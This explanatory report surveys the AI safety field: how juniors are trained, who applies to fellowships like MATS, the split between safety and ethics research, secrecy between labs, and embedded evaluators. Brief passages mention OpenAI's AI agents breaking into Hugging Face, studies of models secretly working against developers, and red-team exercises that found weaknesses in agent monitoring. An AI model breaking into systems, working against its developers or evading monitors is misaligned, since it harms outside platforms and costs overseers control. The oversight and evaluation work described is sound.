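Pessimists expect employers to stop hiring juniors once agents can do their work, and so to stop producing seniors. The interviews suggest that seniors gain more from agents than juniors do. Experienced engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell the agent what to fix, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. An employer may therefore decide that adding two juniors to a senior with agents would only create more work.

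Suppose, in the mentor model, that agents double the research each mentor gets done, but employers stop training anyone. For four years, people already in training keep the number of mentors growing as before. After that, nobody replaces the 5% who leave each year. For about 12 years, total output stays above what it would have been without agents, and then it falls below. If 20% of trainees would have become mentors instead of 10%, the advantage lasts about nine years.

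On these assumptions, then, someone who expects dangerous AI within five years should worry little about the loss of junior jobs. Benton, for instance, thinks AI agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 20 years should worry a lot. The calculation makes the trade look better than it is by ignoring the research that trainees do themselves, and worse than it is by assuming that agents never improve beyond the first doubling. If agents eventually learn to choose problems and judge results as well as a senior researcher, the field might not need new seniors to do the research, but it would still need people who could tell whether the agents' work was good.

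Agents could also help juniors learn. A junior who can run ten experiments in the time one used to take gets more practice at predicting which will work. The benefit could be large if this raised the share of trainees who develop good judgement, but it would be small, as the table shows, if it only shortened the path to becoming a mentor. This practice also helps only if the junior understands why an experiment failed, and the engineers who accept an agent's code without checking it are not learning that.

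Employers were still hiring juniors in late 2026. Anthropic had offered permanent jobs to more than 40% of its earlier fellows, and over 2,000 people across the field were expected to finish fellowships that year. Because donors fund most of these programmes, they can keep training people even when no employer would profit from doing so. But becoming a mentor takes years, much longer than the few months a fellowship lasts. Unless funders also pay for longer posts, such as the 6–12 month extensions at MATS, fellows will still need employers willing to spend a senior researcher's time on them.

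## Who enters the field, and how does that shape what it studies?

Most people in AI safety are young and have technical training. Men outnumber women by a wide margin, though the gap is smaller among recent applicants. Many of the field's founders came to it through effective altruism, a movement to find the most useful ways of doing good, or through online forums about reasoning. Most people who now publish safety papers have no visible tie to either. A person's background affects which problems they want to study, but changes in AI models probably explain more of how the field's topics have shifted.

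### What the surveys show

Nobody has surveyed a random sample of safety researchers, because there is no list to draw one from. In the broadest survey, from 2024, about 125 alignment researchers answered questions posted on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. About 55% called themselves politically progressive and only four people conservative, which could be a handicap for a field that needs to persuade conservative politicians.

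The respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and 18% helped lead an organisation, so they weren't all beginners. But people who never read either forum had little chance of seeing the survey. Professors who have studied robustness for fifteen years but never visited LessWrong are probably missing, as are most of their students.

Newer figures on gender come from MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, one of the unsigned analyses of the fellowship's internal records. The last two columns show how many applicants a mentor judged good enough to take. These figures had to be estimated for the two earlier cohorts.

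| MATS cohort | Applicants who gave their gender | Share who were women | Men judged good enough | Women judged good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 517 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Summer 2025 | 845 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 700 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 1,373 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women made up 24% of new computer science doctoral students in 2025, and 25% of all those enrolled, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. MATS attracts a larger share of women than the doctoral programmes that technical safety research recruits from. Nearly 40% of its summer 2026 applicants didn't give their gender, but only 12% of that group would need to be women for the overall share to reach 24%. The comparison isn't quite fair because MATS also takes people for governance work, which appeals to more women.

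Across the four cohorts, mentors judged 8.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women good enough, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So selection at MATS doesn't explain why the field has so many men. Most of the imbalance already exists among applicants. It may be shrinking as newcomers arrive, since the ratio of men to women in the 2024 survey seems to have been closer to five to one among people with less than six months' experience. That figure is very rough because the survey included so few women.

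Applicants have also become better qualified. The share at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26, according to MATS. The figure for summer 2026 is 8%, but the categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so many doctoral applicants are probably missing from the analysis.

Most people on the better-known AI safety fellowships haven't done one before. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* traced 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes through LinkedIn, and only 12.4% listed an earlier AI safety fellowship. The true share is probably higher, since people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. About 80% of those traced seemed to be working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. But the author estimates that the dataset covers only a third to a half of all alumni. If it covers a third, the share of all alumni working in the field could be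 anywhere from 27% to 93%.

Information about nationality is much scarcer. American organisations contributed to about a fifth of published safety articles and Chinese organisations to about an eighth, which gives some idea of where the research happens. Fellowships in Berkeley and London probably give a more Western picture. Race is also hard to compare because many applicants to MATS in winter 2025–26 didn't report theirs.

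### Why do people join?

Fear of catastrophe is an important motive, at least among the field's leaders. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

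AI researchers in general have expected this to take much longer. The middle half of the summit answers fell between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the equivalent range for the automation of all jobs ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, according to a commenter who read the dates off a chart. The commenter attributed most of the gap to who answered, which is probably right, although the questions differed and AI improved a great deal between the two surveys. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years has a much stronger reason to change careers than someone who expects it in a century.

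The summit offers little evidence about people who enter the field for other reasons. An engineer who takes a safety job at Google DeepMind for the interesting work and good pay would probably not be invited. Such people may be common on company safety teams, but no survey has measured how many there are.

### The influence of effective altruism and the forums

Effective altruists usually compare problems by how much harm they cause, how few people work on them and how much extra effort would help. When only a handful of people worked on AI safety, it looked extremely neglected, and the possible harm was enormous. Rationalists, who try to reason more accurately and correct their own biases, reached similar conclusions on LessWrong, a forum Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. People could discuss AI catastrophe there when few academics took the idea seriously.

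Effective altruists also built the institutions that turned this interest into jobs. 80,000 Hours advised people to work on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid many of their salaries. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, is an example of someone who moved through this network. Kidd organised an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021, during a physics PhD, and became co-director of MATS in 2022. Kidd has since taken on eight other roles as a board member, adviser or grantmaker, including one at Pivotal.

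But most effective altruists don't work on AI. A companion survey in 2024 asked about 250 of them to rate causes, and they rated global health, animal welfare and effective giving above AI risk. They wrongly predicted that the community would put AI risk near the top. The survey left out people doing technical alignment work, which lowers the score for AI somewhat. Even so, the movement's influence on AI safety seems to have come mainly from its funders and a committed minority.

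Also in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnographic study of this network's online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction had merged into a single community, whose recruitment and research strengthened each other. For example, a student might keep meeting people who already agree about what matters while reading about AI catastrophe on a forum, getting career advice, winning a prize for a paper on the same question and then posting the paper on the forum.

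This account of how the early field worked is convincing, but it draws on the community's own forums and prizes, so it can't show how much safety research happens elsewhere. A community that recruits mainly people who agree with it can still be right about the danger.

People inside the field made some of the same criticisms. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) most often complained that the movement was insular, relied too much on theoretical argument, put people off with strange or extreme views and had ignored policy as a route to safety. The interviewer chose people partly for their range of views and partly because they were easy to reach, so we can't tell from the interviews how common these complaints were in the field as a whole.

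Effective altruism still influences whom the field regards as its leaders. One commenter on the survey said that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit. Another objected that the organisers had mainly invited people from one group of like-minded organisations, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and extinction. An organiser replied that the event did select for people with this outlook, but that their views varied widely.

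### What changed when other people arrived?

Most safety papers at the main ML conferences now come from people with no traceable link to the safety organisations or their funders. These researchers can study why a model gives deceptive answers without accepting any particular view of human extinction. Their arrival has made safety research much easier to do in an ordinary university department, and has probably shifted the average paper towards faults in present models.

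The fellowships were cautious about recruiting more widely. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, from 2023, describes how MATS had begun advertising on Twitter and the video channels of Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. MATS expected these adverts to lower the average quality of applicants, but by then they hadn't brought in a very large number of applications. MATS received 1,184 applications for summer 2024 and about 2,200 for summer 2026.

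Fellowships now also recruit people who don't plan to do ML research. In winter 2024–25, MATS divided its mentors into five tracks: oversight and control, evaluations, interpretability, agency, and governance and strategy. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027, which also cover biosecurity, computer security and the founding of new organisations. In November 2026 Larkin added two new programmes to a map of routes into the field: a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy.

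Governance work draws on a wider range of subjects than technical research. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows from various professions and academic disciplines, some of whom took on topics entirely new to them. This suggests that newcomers can change what they work on, though without numbers we can't tell how often they do.

### Does a person's background affect what they study?

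The best evidence comes from 719 people who applied to MATS for summer 2024 or winter 2024–25. Interest in interpretability skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. A likely reason is what they had studied, since about 80% of the applicants from physics and software engineering were men, while about 60% of those from the humanities were women. They all applied within about a year of each other, with the same AI models available, so progress in AI can't explain the difference.

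Beliefs also matter. Summit respondents who expected very capable AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of AI seizing power for itself, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Inviting more people from either group would have changed the summit's recommendations.

But an applicant's interests don't determine what the field studies, because mentors and programmes decide how many projects there are on each topic. A humanities graduate who wants to do governance work, for example, needs a place on a governance project. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp in December 2026, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. The lists are useful because they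 show, before any papers are written, what senior researchers want newcomers to do.

Project counts are an imperfect measure because one project can have several themes and projects differ greatly in size. SPAR lists one project, on detecting signs of deception inside a model, under alignment, AI control and interpretability, so it could count once or three times. SPAR's 137 projects for spring 2026 had room for about 340 people, who would supply about 4,250 hours a week at 12.5 hours each, the middle of SPAR's range. A MATS cohort of 120 people working 40 hours a week would supply 4,800 hours, usually from far fewer listed streams. An unweighted count would therefore overstate the importance of the topics most common in SPAR.

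According to MATS, 87 people applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25. Of these, 24 worked on interpretability, 18 on oversight and control, 14 on evaluations, and the remaining 31 on agency or on governance and strategy. About two-thirds of the applicants therefore worked in three areas of technical research that rely mostly on experiments on models.

### How do existing researchers pass on their topics?

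Mentors usually take on people to work on the mentor's research. Suppose 2% of mentors study a neglected topic, each mentor trains the same number of people, and everyone stays with their mentor's subject. Then 2% of the next generation of mentors will still study that topic, however important it turns out to be.

Recruiting from outside can change this, but slowly. If a fifth of new mentors come from other fields, and 20% of these outsiders study the neglected topic, its share rises to

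0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

after one generation and about 11% after three. If it takes five years for a trainee to become a mentor, that is 15 years.

The way MATS scored applicants for summer 2026 strengthened this effect. For experimental research, it multiplied each person's research score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. Research then counted for half of the total. Take two applicants who score 80 out of 100 on everything. The one with directly relevant experience gets a total of 80, and the one with distant experience gets

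0.5 × 0.6 × 80 + 0.5 × 80 = 64

Even with a perfect research score, the second applicant would reach only 70. A fellowship lasts twelve weeks, so it makes sense to prefer people who can start quickly. But a psychologist with an excellent research record would find it very hard to compete with an ML student who had already worked on the mentor's topic.

Fellows also have reasons to stay with their mentor's topic afterwards. MATS reports that 21 people in the 2025 survey of former fellows credited it with a reference from their mentor. Employers rely heavily on references from people they trust, and a mentor's opinion matters most to employers who do similar work. MATS tries to counteract this. When it chose extra mentors for winter 2024–25, it considered both how highly its advisers rated them and whether they would make the research more varied.

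ML training may also steer people towards problems that allow quick experiments. The alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theory. Yet they generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and that it left many plausible approaches unexplored. The survey's analysts suspected that people favoured evaluations and interpretability because progress there is easier to see and measure, and brings more prestige. The analysts' own organisation pursues neglected approaches, so they had some stake in this explanation.

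Short fellowships also favour research that produces results quickly. Someone whose experiments take a week each can run about a dozen during a MATS placement and have something to present at the end. A researcher pursuing a theoretical idea that needs two years of thought may have nothing to show by then, and so a weaker application for the next job.

Funders can change the mix more quickly, because they can pay for work that employers and conferences don't reward. If Resolution grows as planned, a single grant will support a number of alignment researchers equal to 7–13% of the technical staff that McAleese counted in 2025. Funders have much less influence on the conferences, since only about 5% of the safety papers there acknowledge money from Open Philanthropy. A foundation can greatly affect what nonprofits and fellowships study but may have very little effect on an ML department with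 government grants.

### Do topics simply follow the models?

A different explanation is that researchers study whatever current models make possible. Nobody could test whether a chatbot deceives its users before capable chatbots existed. On this view, a field of philosophers and lawyers would also have turned to language models around 2023, though perhaps with different questions.

Interpretability overtook robustness as the largest safety topic in papers at the main conferences in 2023, and most authors had no link to the safety organisations. Effective altruist mentors had never trained or funded these researchers, so they can't have steered many of them. Machine learning training can't easily explain the change either, because the researchers had the same kind of training before it.

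Established researchers change direction too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from its ambition to reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for making AGI go well, and judges its progress by experimental results. Its members' education hadn't changed, which counts against the idea that people simply repeat what they learned. But the shift fits the idea that the field rewards problems with quick, measurable results.

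The available models only partly explain which topics researchers study. Researchers can study AI control and "model organisms" with existing models, yet the main conferences have almost no papers on either. Some researchers publish this work on forums instead, but that choice also depends on who they are and whom they want to reach.

Both explanations can be true. New models explain much of why almost everyone's topics change from year to year, while background and mentoring explain more of why two people choose different topics in the same year. A good test would compare the 2026 conference papers linked to the safety organisations with the rest. If both groups had nearly the same mix of topics, the people who enter through fellowships would be having little effect on what the field publishes. If the linked papers included much more work on deception and loss of control, the researchers'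 beliefs and training would be the likely reason.

### Should the field recruit beyond ML?

More than 55% of the alignment researchers in the 2024 survey thought the field should draw on more disciplines. Respondents suggested psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy. One complained that alignment was "dominated by computer scientists who don't know much about human nature". The women were somewhat more likely than the men to want more disciplines involved, and less likely to think that an alignment researcher needs a technical degree.

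The strongest practical argument for recruiting people from outside ML is that some safety problems aren't ML problems. An expert on neural networks may not know how to stop a spy from stealing a model's weights, and a lawyer is better able to write a rule that courts will uphold. Social scientists can study whether people notice when an AI system gives them bad advice, which a test of the system alone can't show. These recruits also don't all need supervision from the same few senior ML researchers, so the field could train more of them without taking mentors away from technical work.

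The post *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, by a graduate of a selective pre-university fellowship, argues that nearly all entry programmes aim to produce researchers, although people in the field broadly agree that research isn't its most neglected career. That focus is weaker now that there are new tracks and programmes for security specialists and founders.

The summit survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 areas as most needing significantly more resources, and they favoured advocacy, policy, work to influence companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three areas at random, about 21% would have chosen each area. But the question was about where to add resources, so someone who believes technical research matters most could still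 leave it out because it already has more money than the other areas.

People who would put ML skill first can reply that the most serious problems are still technical. No law can make a powerful model safe if nobody knows how to train a safe one, and an auditor who doesn't understand how models behave can easily miss a dangerous ability. Many of the unfilled posts at organisations like METR need someone who has run large ML projects, which rules out a lawyer. Learning enough ML to design a good experiment also takes years, whereas an ML researcher can often ask a lawyer or psychologist about a particular question.

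This argument is strongest for senior people. A field short of technical supervisors gains much more from another experienced ML researcher than from another graduate who has taken the same courses as hundreds of unsuccessful applicants. One summit respondent thought most fellowships already act as "internship programmes for the labs", and wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could start organisations and bring in their colleagues. A security engineer with fifteen years' experience might meet that need better than a new graduate in either ML or law.

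## Why is it hard to build one community of safety researchers?

AI safety researchers belong to several groups that only partly overlap. People who study present harms such as bias rarely write papers with people who study how to control very capable systems. Part of the field publishes on forums and company websites that many academics don't read, and staff at rival companies can't tell each other much of what they know. One foundation supplies most of the charitable money, and many of the best-known organisations are in or near San Francisco or London. The field is also growing so fast that about half its members may have joined within the past two years. Some of these barriers are useful, though. For example, an auditor who is close friends with a company's staff is less independent.

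### The split between AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics research deals mainly with harms that AI systems already cause, such as unfair loan decisions, and with who should be held responsible for them. It falls within AI safety in the broad sense, but it has its own roots in law, social science and applied philosophy.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They began with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords, then had a language model remove those on other subjects. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, and just 609 contained both.

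They then looked at who had written papers together among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations joined two people on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration across the divide is included in both groups but counted only once in the total. The three percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 collaborations joining two safety researchers, 36 joining two ethics researchers and 17 crossing the divide. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to side, only about 51 of the 100 would have joined people on the same side, so the divide is real and large.

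This arithmetic has no separate category for mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out of the 83.1% or assigned each to the nearer side. Either way, the figure doesn't show how many people have published on both subjects. But a safety researcher with ten papers would count as mixed if just one contained the word "misinformation", which is on the ethics list. Many mixed authors are probably specialists who published once on the other subject.

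The study's other main claim is that a few people connect safety and ethics researchers, and the evidence for this is much weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific authors, who would link any two groups. The distances don't show a simple gap between the fields either. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from their own.

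The two sides also disagree about priorities. Some ethics researchers argue that concern about extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes in how someone trains a model. The ethics researchers' argument depends on where the resources would otherwise have gone. A foundation that funds AI safety because it fears extinction might never have paid for work on fairness, so its grants may take nothing from ethics. Legislators' time is more clearly limited, so a hearing on extinction leaves less time for problems such as biased hiring software.

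Roytburg and Miller propose three remedies: tests that check a model for both jailbreaking and unfair treatment of groups, conferences with mixed review panels, and an exchange of methods. For example, interpretability tools from safety research could help an ethics researcher find out why a bank's model rejects applicants.

Their own data suggest that shared conferences won't achieve much alone. The two specialist ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of the papers. Even if all of those were pure ethics papers, at least half of the pure ethics papers must have appeared at the general conferences on ML and language, where safety researchers publish too. The two sides already meet there but still rarely write papers together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to unite them, puts their topics in different tracks in its call for papers. Shared tests or grants for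 joint projects look more promising, because they give people a reason to collaborate.

### Would a broader definition of safety help?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the field should welcome anyone who works on making AI systems safe, whatever their motive. They warn that tying AI safety to extinction may shut out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to think the field has nothing to do with present systems, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. They compare AI safety with aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long worked on ordinary reliability as well as on disasters. They don't want the field to drop the subject of extinction, and they hope newcomers will look at it afresh.

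Others have the opposite worry, that a broad label will hide how little work deals with catastrophe. The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh itself gives this some support. It sorted its 383 papers into eight types of risk, and the few papers on existential risk fell into the least common type. Its search ended in November 2023, before most of the recent growth in research on language models, so the balance may have changed.

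Suppose a funder has $100 million for AI safety, and 5% of the proposals that fit the broad definition concern loss of control. If the funder divides the money in proportion, that work gets $5 million, while under the narrow definition it might get all $100 million. The broad definition would have to attract 20 times as much money for research on loss of control to get the same amount. That might happen in a government budget, where fairness and reliability have wide support, but probably not at a foundation that already worries about extinction.

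Funders and companies could avoid much of this conflict by reporting work on catastrophic risk separately. For instance, a company that says it has 200 safety staff could also say how many of them study systems that might escape control. Conferences could still invite a broad range of researchers. Separate reporting wouldn't persuade anyone to collaborate, but it would make a broad field less likely to give a false impression of progress.

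### Forums, company blogs and conferences

Researchers on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong can post an idea the day they finish writing it and get comments within hours. A conference paper takes months to get through review. But a university researcher usually needs peer-reviewed papers to get a job, and a forum post counts for little. People at nonprofits and companies need conference papers less, so the two groups have different incentives as well as habits.

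Academic researchers and forum writers can easily miss each other's work. A doctoral student may reinvent an idea that forum readers discussed under another name three years earlier. Forum writers may repeat a mistake that academics corrected long ago. Nobody has measured how often either happens.

Differences in where researchers publish also distort studies of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the forums and most preprints, while Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, journals and company reports. Their omissions may make the ethics and safety sides look closer than they are, because the people most worried about AI seizing power, such as those who study control, publish little at the main ML conferences and may have few co-authors who work on ethics.

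Fellowships have so far been the most successful way to connect the forums with academic machine learning. MATS, which recruits many of its mentors from the network around the forums, led more safety papers at the three largest ML conferences than any other single organisation. When a fellow turns a mentor's forum idea into a conference paper, other academics can test it.

Evaluators who work inside companies publish their findings as reports on their own websites rather than at conferences, sometimes after the company has removed material. Other researchers can read these reports, but a peer reviewer couldn't ask to see the removed material. As more of the important facts about frontier models come out this way, academics will depend more on the evaluators' judgement.

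### Secrecy between rival companies

Safety researchers at different companies often study the same problem but cannot compare results. If a team at Anthropic discovers why a training method makes models deceptive, it may be unable to explain the finding to Google DeepMind without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

METR ran into this problem when it tried to find out how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and they interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect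 confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That concern is reasonable even for someone who cares only about safety, since a published shortcut would help every company build powerful AI sooner. Keeping the shortcut private also suits Anthropic commercially. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain in general terms what was missing, but a researcher at another company can't check the reasoning and has to decide how far to trust METR.

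Staff can also lose their jobs over what they share. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The three denied mishandling information and wrote in an open letter that the company's account of the firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

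According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the three fired employees had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The whole field could learn from that kind of incident. Outsiders can't judge who is right, because the facts in dispute are confidential. Either way, a cautious employee now has more reason to avoid talking to outside safety groups.

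### What the open letters achieved

Employees of rival companies can still act together in public. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter on military uses of AI. They believed the US government was pressing each company to drop its ethical limits by making it fear that the others would do so first. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their reply that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

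The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* argues that the world may need time to deal with new risks once AI automates AI research, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate, coordinated pace of AI development. An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later reported more than 1,290.

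The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Anthropic's chief executive and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Suppose most researchers at two companies would accept a slower pace if the other company slowed down too, but each group assumes the other wouldn't. A public list of names corrects that mistake without revealing anyone's research.

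The letter is weaker evidence of a single safety community than its number of signatures suggests. Olson estimated that four leading companies had about 373 full-time safety staff, less than a third of the number who signed. The letter and the estimate cover slightly different companies, but most signatories must work on something other than safety. Most employees also took little risk by signing, because their own bosses had signed. The signatories asked governments to act, but didn't ask the companies to let their safety teams share findings. Four months later, safety researchers publicly disagreed over the statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

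### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside several companies could carry knowledge between them. In September 2026 frontier companies promised to give such evaluators access similar to that of their own employees. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive it, although METR staff had been working there since August. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations:

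| Evaluator | Company | Size or length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | six people | risks, incidents and safety practices |
| METR | OpenAI | two assessments | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | six people for four months | whether models secretly work against their developers |
| Transluce | OpenAI | six weeks | whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough |
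| Goodfire | OpenAI | a team of interpretability researchers | what happens inside models during training |

The agreement with Anthropic seems the more open of the two. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's team has Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

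At OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Goodfire but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

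The rule about conversations matters for building a community because researchers learn a lot from informal talk about what failed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work as essential to the agreement. Explaining those limits helps readers judge Apollo's conclusions, but it doesn't give them the missing information.

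METR may be the best link between the companies, because it has seen inside several of them. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, in an exercise published in March 2026. METR and someone from Redwood Research carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October. Both exercises found new weaknesses. METR can't share one company's secrets with the other, but if it finds the same type of weakness at both, it can warn everyone about that type.

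Some subjects also seem easier to discuss openly than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot on whether AI agents might act against their developers, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models. With some exceptions that the report notes, the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic removed a lot from the later study, which was about how fast the company improves its models, a subject much more useful to competitors.

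So far these links are small. Six people from Apollo Research will spend a combined two years working at OpenAI, where about 200 people work on safety, broadly defined. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the companies ignore their findings.

### Can evaluators be close to the people they check?

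Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some company staff. In Gyges's view, an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

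Shared offices and friendships help researchers exchange ideas and trust each other's work, but an evaluator may find it harder to publish a damaging report about a friend's team. METR disclosed its ties and Anthropic's redactions, which counts in its favour. But disclosure doesn't remove this conflict, and it can't show what a less friendly evaluator would have found.

OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its evaluators. Cooling-off periods usually stop people from moving straight between an auditor and the company it audits, so they protect independence by limiting movement that would otherwise bring organisations together. The field could reduce this problem by letting academics and company researchers collaborate as closely as they like, while a smaller, separate group of evaluators keeps more distance. But with so few experienced people, organisations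 will be tempted to use the same ones for both collaboration and evaluation.

### One main funder and two main centres

The field depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which probably supplies well over half of its philanthropic money. This makes the field fragile. If a foundation that gives 60% of the money halves its grants, the other donors together have to give 75% more to keep the total the same. Relying on one funder can also discourage open disagreement, because a researcher who thinks the foundation favours the wrong problems has few other places to apply and may keep quiet. No survey has measured how often this happens. On the other hand, a single large funder can notice when two groups are doing the same work and introduce them.

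New donors would help, and money is arriving. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But much of the future money may come from people who made their fortunes at the companies the field studies. Government grants and ordinary university budgets are more independent, although a change of government can end them quickly.

The field is also concentrated in a few places. METR, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI are in Berkeley, while Apollo Research, Britain's AI Security Institute and several fellowships are in London. People there meet future colleagues, as Apollo's founders did at MATS, and easily hear about jobs. A good researcher in Delhi or Beijing misses these opportunities, and visa rules may prevent them from moving.

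Remote programmes such as SPAR and free teaching materials such as ARENA's have spread the skills much further. They do less to build trust, because someone who has only worked by video call will know fewer people who can recommend them. Work inside companies could add to the geographic concentration. For example, Transluce will do its assessment at OpenAI's offices, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. London-based organisations that want similar work will have to send people to California.

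### How growth makes a field younger

When a field grows quickly, newcomers soon make up a large part of it. If it grows at a yearly rate g and nobody leaves, the share of members who joined in the last two years is

1 − 1 / (1 + g)²

At 40% growth, this is 1 − 1/1.96 = 49%. At 21%, it is 1 − 1/1.4641 = 32%. If some people leave each year, the field needs even more newcomers to grow at the same rate:

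| Yearly growth | Under two years in the field, if nobody leaves | Under two years, if 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 32% | 45% |
| 30% | 41% | 52% |
| 40% | 49% | 59% |

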